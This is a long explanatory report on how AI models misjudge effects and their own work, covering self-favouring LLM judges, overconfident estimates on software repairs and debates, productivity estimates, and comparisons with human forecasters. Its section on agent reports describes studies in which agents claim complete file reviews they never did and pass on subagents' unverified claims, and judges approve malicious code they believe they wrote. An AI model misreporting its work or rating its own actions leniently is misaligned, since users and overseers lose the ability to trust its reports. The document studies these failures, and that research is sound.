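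On the programming problems, GPT-5's ratio was 20, the highest of the twelve. But 97% of its verdicts were correct, and the ratio can be large even when mistakes are rare. The tests GPT-5 failed may also have been harder than those other models failed, although Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty. On simple writing instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly distinguishable from 1.

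HealthBench, a test of medical advice, is closer to persuasion because many of its criteria concern tone and communication. GPT-5 was about 1.5 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, while Llama 4 Maverick was only 0.71 times as likely. GPT-5's favouritism raised its overall score about 4 points above the score given by a panel of models. Criteria about communication produced more favouritism than criteria about accuracy. The comparison involved no doctors, so the figures measure how a judge differs from other models, which can also be wrong as a panel.

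### When a model treats the work as its own

A judge might favour its own work because of its style, or because the prompt indicates that the work is its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed style as a factor. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. Every model then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one.

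Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average ratings. Kimi K2.6 rated its own at 4.88 and the others' at 3.79, but nearly all the other judges rated Kimi's selections highly too. The researchers adjusted for the quality of each selection and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The average advantage for a model's own selections fell to 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

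The result changed when the researchers labelled some selections as "your own selection" and others as the work of "another language model". Half of the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9, and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own. Compared with the unlabelled ratings, the "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them.

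The unlabelled part of this experiment could not detect a preference for familiar prose, and a persuasive message would contain such prose. Other evidence suggests that style contributes to the bias. When Chen and colleagues had a third model rewrite the answers of two Llama models in the same style, the smaller model's bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

A conversation can also imply authorship without any label. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same code or action either when a user presented it in a new conversation or when it appeared as something the model had just written or done. Models rated the work as more correct and less risky when it appeared to be their own, and in one test they became five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction. In *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*,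 a shorter paper on the same bias, researchers forced models to click a phishing link, and the models then rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

The leniency was greater for bad work than for good work, which made the ratings less informative as well as higher. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated working code from broken code, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.99 when models saw their code in a new conversation and 0.89 when they rated it in the reply where they wrote it. More reasoning before the verdict did not reliably help. The effect was strongest when the model had actually produced the work, so a developer who tests a judge on prepared examples may miss it.

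Telling a model that it had written something made little difference in these tests, but labels clearly mattered in the story experiment. This may be because a set of story ingredients has no correct score, so a label could influence a judge more than it would for broken code. The story experiment also compared "own" with "other" labels, so the gap it measured combines a rise in scores from the "own" label with a fall from the "other" label.

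None of these researchers asked models to predict an effect on readers. But if someone has a chatbot write a fundraising email and then asks in the same conversation whether it will work, they create the conditions in which models are most lenient. When o3-mini simulated readers, its prompts contained no sign of who had written the headlines, so labels and conversational cues can't explain its overestimates. A preference for its own style still might.

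### When poor judgment looks like favouritism

A model might also prefer its own work because it can't recognise better work. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its office, graded by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a graphic-design task in which Claude Fable 5.1 made a chart too cluttered to communicate its point, while a human designer made a simple, clear one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard in the next round. The tests measured the quality of the models' work, not how the models would judge it.

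But a model that doesn't recognise why the designer's simple chart is better may both make cluttered charts and prefer them. If it then chose its own chart over the designer's, the choice would look like favouritism. Researchers could test this by showing it a cluttered chart by another model beside the designer's. If it prefers the cluttered chart just as strongly, the problem is its standard of quality, not who made the chart. Either way, the model would recommend the worse option to someone choosing between a model's draft and a person's.

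### Does favouritism explain the overestimates?

Favouritism could in principle inflate an estimated effect. In the headline study, o3-mini simulated readers who compared its own rewrites with MSNBC's originals. A slight preference for its own wording would raise only the ratings of the rewrites, and the difference would look like a treatment effect.

Five models that had not written the headlines also overestimated the effects, which is evidence against favouritism. It doesn't rule favouritism out, because all five came from OpenAI, like o3-mini, and Pombal and colleagues found that judges can favour models from their own family as well as themselves.

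The stronger evidence comes from experiments in which people wrote the messages. GPT-4 still predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Models can therefore overestimate effects without favouring their own writing, and by enough to account for errors like o3-mini's. Favouritism could still add to the error, but the studies of judges can't show by how much, because they measure a model's surplus of votes for its own wrong answers, which can't be converted into points of trust among readers.

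### An experiment that could separate the two

Researchers could measure both errors at once by having several models write messages on the same topic, having every model predict the effect of every message, and then measuring the effects in a randomised experiment on people. Nobody appears to have done this. The story experiment by Chae and colleagues, in which ten models judged selections by all ten, could serve as a template, but researchers would need to add a human outcome to compare with the models' ratings, which the original did not measure.

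Here is an invented example with two models, A and B. The numbers are effects in percentage points.

| | A's messages | B's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Measured in people | 2 | 3 |
| Predicted by A | 7 | 7 |
| Predicted by B | 3 | 5 |

Model A overestimates the effect of its own messages by 5 points and of B's by 4. Model B overestimates the effect of its own messages by 2 points and of A's by 1. Each model therefore adds 1 point for its own work, and the rest is general overestimation, 4 points for A and 1 for B. A researcher who asked the models only about their own messages would see errors of 5 and 2 points, and might wrongly conclude that A favours itself far more than B does.

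With real data, one model's messages may also be easier to overrate than another's, whoever is predicting. Averaging the two comparisons removes this problem:

favouritism = ½ × [(A's prediction for A − A's prediction for B) + (B's prediction for B − B's prediction for A)]

In the example, this gives ½ × [(7 − 7) + (5 − 3)] = 1 point. A's general optimism cancels out because it raises both of A's predictions, and the strength of each model's messages cancels out because both models predict it.

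This formula does not include the measured effects, so researchers could look for a surplus before recruiting anyone. They would still need participants to measure the general error and to find out whether the surplus is a mistake. A model might predict larger effects for its own messages because it detects strengths in them that other models do not. If so, the surplus would bring its predictions closer to the measured effects.

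Measuring the effects on people would be expensive because persuasive effects are small and take many participants to detect. Suppose people's answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25 points. With 1,250 people reading one model's messages and another 1,250 reading none, the estimated effect would have a standard error of 1 point. That is precise enough to detect A's overestimates of 4 and 5 points, but not B's overestimate of 1. Each additional model that writes messages would require another 1,250 readers, while an additional model that only makes predictions would require none.

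The models that write the messages should come from different companies, so that favouritism within a model family isn't mistaken for general error. People should write some of the messages too, to show whether models overrate machine writing in general. The models should first make their predictions in new conversations, without being told who wrote each message. Researchers could then have them repeat the predictions with true and false author labels, and again in the conversation where each model wrote its messages. This would show how much apparent authorship adds to the error. It wouldn't require more readers, because the measured effects of the messages would stay the same.

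## Do models also overstate what they have accomplished at work?

Software repairs either pass their tests or fail them, and a model can look for faults in the code without predicting anyone's reaction. If models also overestimate their success at repairs, a poor understanding of people can't be the only reason their self-assessments are too high.

### Predicted and actual success at repairing software

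Kaddour and colleagues tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult problems in real software projects. On average, a solution changed 107 lines in four files. For each task, one agent attempted the solution and a separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the code but not run it, so it couldn't look up the test results.

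| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate on reviewing the finished repair | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate on looking for bugs in it | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Every estimate in the table is far above the success rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful repairs were below 30%. Favouritism towards their own work doesn't explain the overestimates, because GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro also overestimated each other's repairs.

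The averages show poor *calibration*, but a manager deciding which repairs to check by hand also needs *discrimination*, the ability to tell working repairs from failed ones. The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen working repair got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing scores 0.5. An agent that gave every one of Gemini's repairs a 22% chance of working would have no average error, but it would score 0.5 and wouldn't help the manager choose which to check.

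Estimates made before the attempt distinguished successful repairs from failed ones slightly better than reviews of the finished repair did. The scores were 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini. This is surprising, because the early estimates used strictly less information. None of the differences is statistically significant, and with so few successes the scores are imprecise (the interval for Claude's early estimates runs from 0.49 to 0.78). But all three models scored higher before the attempt, and there is no sign that seeing the repair helped.

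Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code reassures the agent reviewing it. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. The estimated chance of success beforehand was 45%, with a warning that the exact name of an internal setting would be hard to find. The agent that reviewed the finished code found its logic sound and put the chance at 82%, but the change failed.

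The researchers then told reviewers to search for bugs before estimating the chance that a repair was correct. In a task about a library catalogue, a one-line repair also failed. A reviewer asked only whether it was correct had given it an 85% chance, while a reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later step would still leave out the new field, and gave it 25%.

The new instructions lowered average estimates by 12 to 15 points and improved the calibration of all three models. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates, however, fell about as much on working repairs (11 points) as on failed ones (12), so the instructions made it less optimistic but no better at spotting failures. A simple numerical correction fitted to the known results would have improved its calibration more. Claude's estimates fell more on failed repairs (16 points) than on working ones (8), as did Gemini's (18 and 5). This suggests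 that both models were finding real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant.

Models can also be too pessimistic. When the researchers asked for estimates during the work, confidence usually fell as the attempt went on. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate was 17%, ten percentage points below its actual success rate. But confidence fell about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed, so a developer could not have used the drop to decide which attempts to stop.

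Asking several models would not have solved the problem either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the attempt on whether a repair was more likely to work or fail, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

These results come from 100 tasks in one field, and from models that several newer ones have since outperformed. Agents at work can usually run some tests, so their estimates should be better than those of a reviewer who can only read.

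### Reports of work that never happened

When a model finishes a task, it sends a final report to the user, who may act on it. That report can mislead even if the model would have given an accurate estimate of its probability of success when asked directly.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied such reports in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They define *overclaiming* as stating, in the final response, an action or level of completion that the agent's records contradict, such as claiming to have read a file it never opened. The definition doesn't depend on intent or on the quality of the work, so an agent that reads every file but misses an obvious fault has not overclaimed.

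The researchers gave agents five jobs that involved reviewing a collection of files:

- turning a software team's list of pending work into a planning brief
- checking a set of mathematical proofs
- auditing the security of a billing service
- reviewing the configuration of a company's computing infrastructure
- deciding whether a payments service was ready for release

The files for each job were short enough for every model to process at once. The instructions also asked agents to report the scope of their review, so an agent that skipped files had an obvious place to mention it.

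A program used each agent's records to determine which files it had opened. The test was lenient, since a file counted as opened if the agent had seen a single distinctive line of it. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with the list of opened files and classified what the agent had said about its coverage of the files.

Agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 reviews across twelve models. They explicitly claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and disclosed it in 19.6%. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Misleading reviews ranged from 59% of incomplete reviews for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

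The files contained planted faults. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that disclosed their gaps missed even more (77%), but their users had a reason to look further.

#### When agents delegate

Many agents can delegate parts of a job to subagents, which are copies of a model that work separately and report back. In a second experiment with 1,200 reviews, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade delegation for six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Delegation led to more complete reviews. But depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the delegated reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose the gap. This share was higher than without delegation for the Anthropic models, and close to 100% either way for the OpenAI models.

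These percentages exclude the reviews that delegation made complete, so they don't mean that 83% to 100% of all delegated reviews were misleading. The reviews that stayed incomplete may also be unusual, so it's hard to tell whether delegation changed how agents report or only which reviews were counted.

#### False belief or misleading report?

An agent that falsely claims a full review may have lost track of what it read, so that if asked, it would wrongly answer that it had opened every file. That would be a failure of self-assessment, like the estimates for failed repairs. Or it may be able to list the unread files correctly when asked, yet still claim a full review in its report, which would be a failure of reporting. Smyth and colleagues did not question the agents afterwards, so their results can't distinguish between these failures.

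When one agent did all the reading, its working text included a record of which files it had opened, so it had the information it needed to report accurately. A delegating agent may have had only its subagents' summaries, while the researchers also counted what the subagents had read. Some false claims in the delegation experiment may therefore have been subagents' mistakes that the delegating agent repeated. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

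#### A possible cause in training

Smyth and colleagues propose that training rewards models for appearing to have finished their work. After learning from text, a model goes through further training in which people or programs grade its responses. If the grader sees an agent's summary but not the record of what the agent did, a report that admits to unread files may get a lower grade than one that claims to cover everything, and training would then discourage the model from disclosing what it left out.

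They also describe a version in which the grader makes no mistakes. If training tasks are so easy that the model always does what it reports, doing the work and claiming to have done it earn the same reward. The model could learn either habit, and the difference would appear only later, on a long and tedious job where claiming to have done the work takes much less effort than doing it.

The study tested neither version. The first has some support, because OpenAI has attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. But the later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, so the training either was too narrow or did not carry over to this kind of work.

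The proposal explains misleading reports better than it explains inflated predictions about readers. A model that rates a headline while simulating a reader is not reporting on any work, and graders probably never rewarded it for rating headlines with milder adjectives as more trustworthy.

The rates apply to demanding reviews. The researchers chose large collections of files and scattered the evidence across them, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

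### Two debaters who both expect to win

Debating falls between repairing software and persuading a reader, because success depends on someone else's judgment. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ten models argued over six policy proposals in 60 debates. Each model privately estimated its chance of winning after each of its three speeches. The average estimate from o3-mini, which rewrote the MSNBC headlines, was 77.5% after the opening speech.

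Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. This let the researchers detect overestimation without knowing who had won. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished by putting their own chance of winning at 75% or more, a total of at least 150%.

This reasoning strictly requires both sides to have the same information. Two poker players may each hold cards that win three times out of four, and each can reasonably expect to win until they see the other's hand. Models making their opening speeches were in a similar position, because neither had seen the other's argument, but calibrated estimates would still average 50% over many debates. By the final round, each side had read everything except its opponent's last speech, so the two estimates should have added up to something closer to 100%, but their total moved further from it.

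Models also became more confident when they debated copies of themselves. They knew that their opponent was equally capable, but their average estimate of their chance of winning still rose from 64% to 75%. When the prompt also stated that this chance was exactly 50%, the average rose from 50% to 57%. In another version, the prompt told models to consider why their opponent could win, much as the bug-finding prompt told reviewers to look for faults. Average confidence then rose by only 3 points, but it started at 67%.

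No people judged the debates. The researchers used six AI judges, two copies each of three models, but the judges were unanimous in only 38% of debates and awarded 72% of them to the side opposing the proposal. The researchers considered these verdicts too unreliable for their main findings. The study therefore shows that the estimates were too high on average, but not which debaters were overconfident or whether the more confident side won more often.

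The models also wrote private notes explaining their estimates. In debates between copies of the same model, when the notes contained a number, it didn't match the stated estimate in 17.6% of cases. The rate was similar, at 20.4%, when the opponent could see the estimate. A stated probability is therefore an imperfect guide even to the model's own written reasoning.

### How much time does Claude save?

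Some self-assessments concern a model's benefit to the person using it, such as the time it saves. This too is a treatment effect.

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) had Claude estimate this benefit from 100,000 conversations with its users. For each conversation, Claude read the transcript and estimated how many hours a competent professional would have needed to do the work alone. A separate prompt asked how many minutes the user had spent on it with Claude, including time for reading, thinking and checking the answers. The saving follows from the two estimates:

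time saved = 1 − (time with Claude / time without Claude)

For example, Claude estimated that some teaching materials would have taken 4.5 hours to develop without AI but took 11 minutes with it, a saving of 96%. Across all the conversations, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and the estimated saving was about 80%.

Anthropic checked the estimates in two ways. It reworded the question about working alone and compared the answers for 1,800 conversations. The answers agreed closely, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93, but consistent answers can all be wrong in the same direction. It also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time. Claude's estimates ranked the tasks almost as well as the developers' advance estimates (correlations of 0.44 and 0.50). But Claude overestimated short tasks,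 underestimated long ones and tended to estimate too high overall.

Both checks concerned only the time a task takes without AI. The saving also depends on the time with AI, and errors in the two estimates can reinforce each other. Suppose a task takes an hour without Claude and half an hour with it, a saving of 50%. If Claude estimates these times as 80 and 16 minutes, the estimated saving is 80%.

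The time a task takes with Claude is easy to underestimate because much of it may not appear in the transcript. The prompt asked Claude to include time spent using its suggestions elsewhere, but Claude couldn't see whether someone spent an hour correcting a report after closing the chat. Anthropic acknowledges that its figures may therefore overstate the time saved. Checking Claude's work can take a long time. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculate that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce.

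Randomised trials include such time if they measure a task from start to finish. Anthropic cites trials that found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one in which people took longer with AI. All these results are well below 80%, but the trials covered other tasks and often used older models, so the gap doesn't measure Claude's error.

Models from other companies may also overestimate the time Claude saves. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had OpenAI's GPT-5 read 5,305 transcripts of seven METR employees working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. METR calculated the time actually spent from when the employees typed their messages. The results implied that Claude Code made these tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast, depending on the employee. But in most of the 34 cases METR checked, GPT-5's estimate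 was longer than a human's.

Even a perfect estimate of how long work would have taken without AI may overstate the time saved, because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. METR asked one employee about eight pieces of finished work and found that 3.5 of them would not have existed without AI. Using AI to write a tool that would have taken two days by hand does not save two days if nobody would have written it otherwise. For this and other reasons, METR treats its figures as a rough upper limit on the real gain.

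A conversation may also save no time if Claude fails at the task. Anthropic had estimated that the time savings from Claude would raise annual growth in American labour productivity by 1.8 percentage points if the whole economy adopted it over ten years. In January 2026, the company adjusted the savings for the probability of success, which lowered the estimate to 1.2 points based on ordinary conversations and 1.0 based on use through other companies' software.

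But Claude also judged the probabilities of success, using the transcripts. The full report gives them as 67% for conversations and 49% for the other uses (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers compared Claude's judgments with human ratings on a small set of transcripts and concluded that the measure is directionally accurate but not exact. If Claude overestimates its success on these tasks as much as it did on software repairs, the correction is too small.

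In a survey of about 9,700 regular Claude users, 86% said that AI had made them faster at work (Anthropic, 2026). This figure is based on their impressions, not on timing their work with and without Claude.

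## Are people any better at predicting their own effect?

People misjudge their own effects too, even on work they know well. In an early 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned whether 16 experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of 246 real tasks from their projects. Angels Den's *the 3x is a feeling* reports that the developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster, but the tasks took 19% longer with it.

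A developer who finishes a task with AI knows how long it took, but not how long it would have taken without AI, so doing the work did little to correct the forecast. Expert forecasters were also "dramatically over-optimistic", even with information about the developers' prior experience, according to a member of the research team whose reply the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. METR (2025) considered this misjudgment a more robust finding than the slowdown, which it suspected might not hold for other ways of working or for later models.

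The slowdown result is now out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (interval 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing. Some developers would not join if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. One held back tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but could not tell from its data by how much.

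In a more recent pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Every participant used AI, so the pilot compares the two models but does not measure the gain over working without AI.

The 2025–26 data suggest that developers can partly tell where AI will help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall.

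Knowing about past errors may also make people more cautious. When METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI adds to the value of their work, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects that its staff had in mind the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured.

### What forecasters expected from nudges

In a study of nudges, people who regularly see measured results made the best forecasts. A *nudge* is a light intervention, such as a clearer letter or a reminder, that steers behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly changing what people pay or earn. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudges reported in academic journals with those tested in 126 randomised trials by two American "nudge units", teams that run such trials for government agencies. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged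 by 8.7 percentage points in the journals and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials, which covered 23 million people.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which small samples made worse. The median nudge published in a journal reached 484 people, enough to reliably detect an effect of 6.3 points. The median nudge-unit intervention reached 10,006 people, enough to detect 0.8 points. If the true effect is 1.4 points, a study with 484 people will usually produce no significant result. The result will be significant only if chance inflates the estimate to about three times the true effect or more, and significant results are the most likely to be published.

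The earlier working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), includes forecasts by 237 academics, government employees and others. They knew that about 17% of people in the nudge units' control groups had done what the agencies wanted, and predicted how much the average nudge would raise that share. The last column divides their forecasts by the measured effect, which was 1.38 percentage points before rounding.

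| Forecasters | Median forecast (points) | Ratio to the measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 86 researchers who had run no field experiments | 5.00 | 3.6 |
| 42 researchers who had run at least five | 3.50 | 2.5 |
| 28 nudge-unit staff | 1.95 | 1.4 |

GPT-4 overestimated effects in survey experiments by a factor of about two, which is well within this range. The comparison is loose because GPT-4 simulated particular experiments, while these people predicted a single average.

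The nudge-unit staff come closest to people judging their own work, but they underestimated the average effect of nudges published in journals, guessing 3.3 percentage points when it was 8.7. DellaVigna and Linos suggest that each group extrapolated from the results it saw most often. The nudge units recorded every trial, including the failures, whereas academics mostly read about successes. However, few nudge-unit staff took part, and the researchers recruited all the forecasters through email lists and Twitter.

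Estimating the typical effect is also easier than picking the best nudge. Each respondent predicted the effects of three nudges from a set of 14. Median forecasts were somewhat higher for nudges that had worked better, but the relationship was not statistically significant, and 14 nudges are too few to tell whether it is real. The relationship was about the same for experienced and inexperienced forecasters.

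### Can professionals pick the message that works?

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) used a survey experiment to measure the effects of far more messages, 172 in all, about 21 political issues. They then collected 22,763 predictions from 1,524 political practitioners and 63,442 from 21,247 members of the public. Both groups did barely better than chance. The practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's once the researchers adjusted for the larger effects the public expected on average. Highly experienced practitioners and those who called themselves experts on an issue did no better either.

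Noise in the measurements may explain some of this failure, as with Anthropic's ratings of arguments, because the experiment produced only about 390 responses per message. Still, a campaign choosing between two of these messages would have done little better with a consultant's intuition than by tossing a coin. GPT-4o's 54.6% success rate at picking the more persuasive of two arguments is poor, but a professional might not do much better.

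Expertise helped more in *Politicizing mask-wearing*, a study in which 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople predicted how seven messages promoting masks would affect Republicans and Democrats. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, and the forecasts correlated with the measured effects, but every group overestimated those effects. The overestimates were larger for Democrats, partly because the messages did not work on them. People can therefore expect the largest effects on the readers who respond least, as o3-mini's simulations did for conservatives with high media trust.

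Predicting behaviour is difficult too. In a megastudy of gym attendance, Milkman and colleagues randomly assigned 61,293 members of a fitness chain to one of 53 interventions, according to *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for Depression*. Small rewards for returning after a missed workout raised weekly visits by up to 27%. The researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that impartial judges had failed to predict which interventions would work best.

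### Why a crowd predicts better than its members

Experts look much better at prediction when researchers average their forecasts. In a study by Lippert and colleagues, the averaged forecasts of 119 researchers correlated at 0.87 with the results, while a single researcher's forecasts correlated at only 0.61 on average. GPT-4 did about as well as the pooled researchers. The 24 effects they predicted came from an experiment on how people judge men and women who get angry at work. GPT-4 is an old model, so its result is weak evidence about current ones.

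Pooling removes errors that point in different directions. For any set of forecasts,

average squared error of the individual forecasts = squared error of their average + spread

where the spread is the average squared distance between each forecast and the average forecast. In this invented example, the true effect is 2 points.

| | Forecasts | Average squared error | Squared error of their average | Spread |
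|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 0, 3, 6 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Three runs of one model | 5, 6, 7 | 16.7 | 16 | 0.7 |

The people disagree widely, and averaging their answers removes most of their error. Averaging hardly helps the model because its three answers are all too high.

Lippert and colleagues' data show a milder version of this. Averaging the researchers' forecasts reduced their mean squared error by about 90%, from 0.22 to 0.02. Averaging 50 runs of GPT-4 reduced it by about 70%, from 0.11 to 0.03. Averaging helped the researchers more because a few of them made wildly wrong forecasts. The median error was 0.09 for both a single researcher and a single run of GPT-4.

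A crowd can also rank effects correctly while misjudging their size. The same study included students, whose individual forecasts were much worse than the researchers'. In one group of students, the averaged forecasts had a correlation of 0.92 with the results, but their squared error was 0.13, more than six times that of the researchers' average. The errors that averaging cancelled were mostly about which effects were larger, while the students' shared misjudgment of size remained. The ranking was also fairly easy, because most of the variation was between the traits people rated, such as competence and warmth, and little of it depended on gender.

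People's errors are not fully independent either. The researchers as a group expected observers to penalise angry women, but this bias did not reliably appear in the experiment. People who have read the same literature can share its mistakes, so a pool should include people with different sources of information.

Simulated participants have even more in common, because one model produces all their answers. Changing the profile in the prompt varies the answers without changing what the model has learned about people. If the model gives too much weight to a few adjectives, most of its simulated readers will too, and adding more readers will just narrow the confidence interval around the wrong effect, as in o3-mini's simulation of the milder headlines. Combining different models helps only if their errors differ, but the eight models that judged Reddit replies agreed with one another more than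 with people.

### What a human reviewer can add

Suppose a health agency requires an employee to approve every message a model writes. The employee reads a draft flu vaccination invitation, sees the model's prediction that it will raise bookings by 6 points, and finds this plausible. The approval adds little evidence that the prediction is right. The employee probably also overestimates the effect of messages, so the two estimates may agree because both are too high.

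Claims that a model predicts "as well as people" can hide how weak this check is. In the *Nature* study of 70 survey experiments, GPT-4 matched pooled human forecasts, which are usually more accurate than one person's. An agency with a single approver has no such pool, but it could ask several employees to write down estimates before they see the model's prediction or one another's. Even the average of those estimates could be too high.

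Researchers can measure how people respond to an intervention instead of guessing. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) describes a test of 22 text messages encouraging flu vaccination among nearly 700,000 patients of Walmart's pharmacies. All 22 raised vaccination compared with no message, and the most effective one told patients that a vaccine was "waiting for you". The organisers still relied partly on their own predictions of impact to choose nine designs from more than thirty proposals, but they used the patients' behaviour to decide what to recommend.

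The winning message's measured effect is probably too high as well. When researchers compare many messages, the winner usually owes some of its lead to luck (the *winner's curse*). Duckworth and Milkman recommend a statistical correction that lowers the estimate of the winner's effect. They also warn that such experiments may need tens or hundreds of thousands of people. If the agency tested messages on a few hundred people and believed only the significant results, its estimates would be exaggerated like those in the journals.

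Survey experiments are a cheaper option, and political campaigns already use them. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed an archive of 146 experiments in which 51 American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. But a survey measures what people say soon after seeing a message, which may not predict what they do later. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* reports a search that found only one study that had tested the same public health messages both in a survey and in the field. That study covered four messages.

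Defenders of human review can reply that predicting effects is only part of a reviewer's job. Reviewers also check whether a message is true, treats people fairly and could harm someone, and an estimated effect covers none of this. A text falsely warning patients that only three doses were left might fill every appointment and count as a large success in a randomised trial. The warning could also frighten a small group of patients without this showing in the average.

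This is a good reason to keep human reviewers, though their approval should not count as evidence that a message works. They should check each message before the trial begins, because a false warning can mislead the real patients who receive it.

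## Can human data correct a model's estimates?

An agency that tests some of its messages on people can use the results to correct a model's estimates. The simplest correction is to multiply every prediction by the same number. A more ambitious one is to train the model on people's answers in past experiments. The most reliable correction requires a new human sample for each message.

### Multiplying every prediction by the same number

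To find the right number, researchers need past interventions with both a prediction and an effect measured in people. They then choose the multiplier that brings the predictions as close as possible to the measured effects. Minimising the squared errors gives

multiplier = sum of (predicted × measured) / sum of (predicted × predicted)

The invented flu messages had predicted effects of 3, 6, 9 and 12 points and true effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The formula gives a multiplier of 90 / 270, or one third, which corrects all four predictions exactly. GPT-4's simulations of survey experiments predicted effects roughly twice as large as the real ones, so the multiplier there would be about one half.

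Real errors are less uniform. In the headline study, the simulated effects of reframing were 1.2 to 2.5 times the human effects, depending on the outcome, so halving them all would make some too small and leave others too large. Researchers could estimate a separate multiplier for each outcome, but they would need a set of measured human effects for each one.

Interventions that do nothing are a bigger problem. Suppose a model predicts that each of ten messages will add 6 points, when five of them add 4 points and five add nothing. The formula again gives one third, so every corrected prediction is 2 points. The average is right, but each individual prediction is wrong, and the five useless messages still look as good as the others.

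Models can also underestimate effects. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes a test on the Upworthy Research Archive, a large public collection of headline experiments that recorded how often people clicked. GPT-4o mini predicted a typical user's click rate for each version of a headline. The predicted effects were only 39% as large as the effect measured in people, and halving them would have reduced that to less than 20%. o3-mini had overreacted to changes in headlines, but it was rating trust in the role of particular readers. A multiplier estimated for one combination of model, prompt and outcome may therefore be badly wrong for another, even when the material is similar.

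Multiplying a model's predictions by a positive number can't change their order or turn a predicted gain into a loss. This correction may help an agency decide whether its best message is worth sending, but not which message is best. It works best for an organisation that keeps testing similar messages on the same outcome. The organisation would have to re-estimate the multiplier whenever it changed models.

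### Training a model on past experiments

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples, so in principle it can correct errors that differ from one kind of intervention to another. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SocSci210, a collection of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 American survey experiments. Each example combines a participant's demographic profile, the text they read, a question and their answer. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

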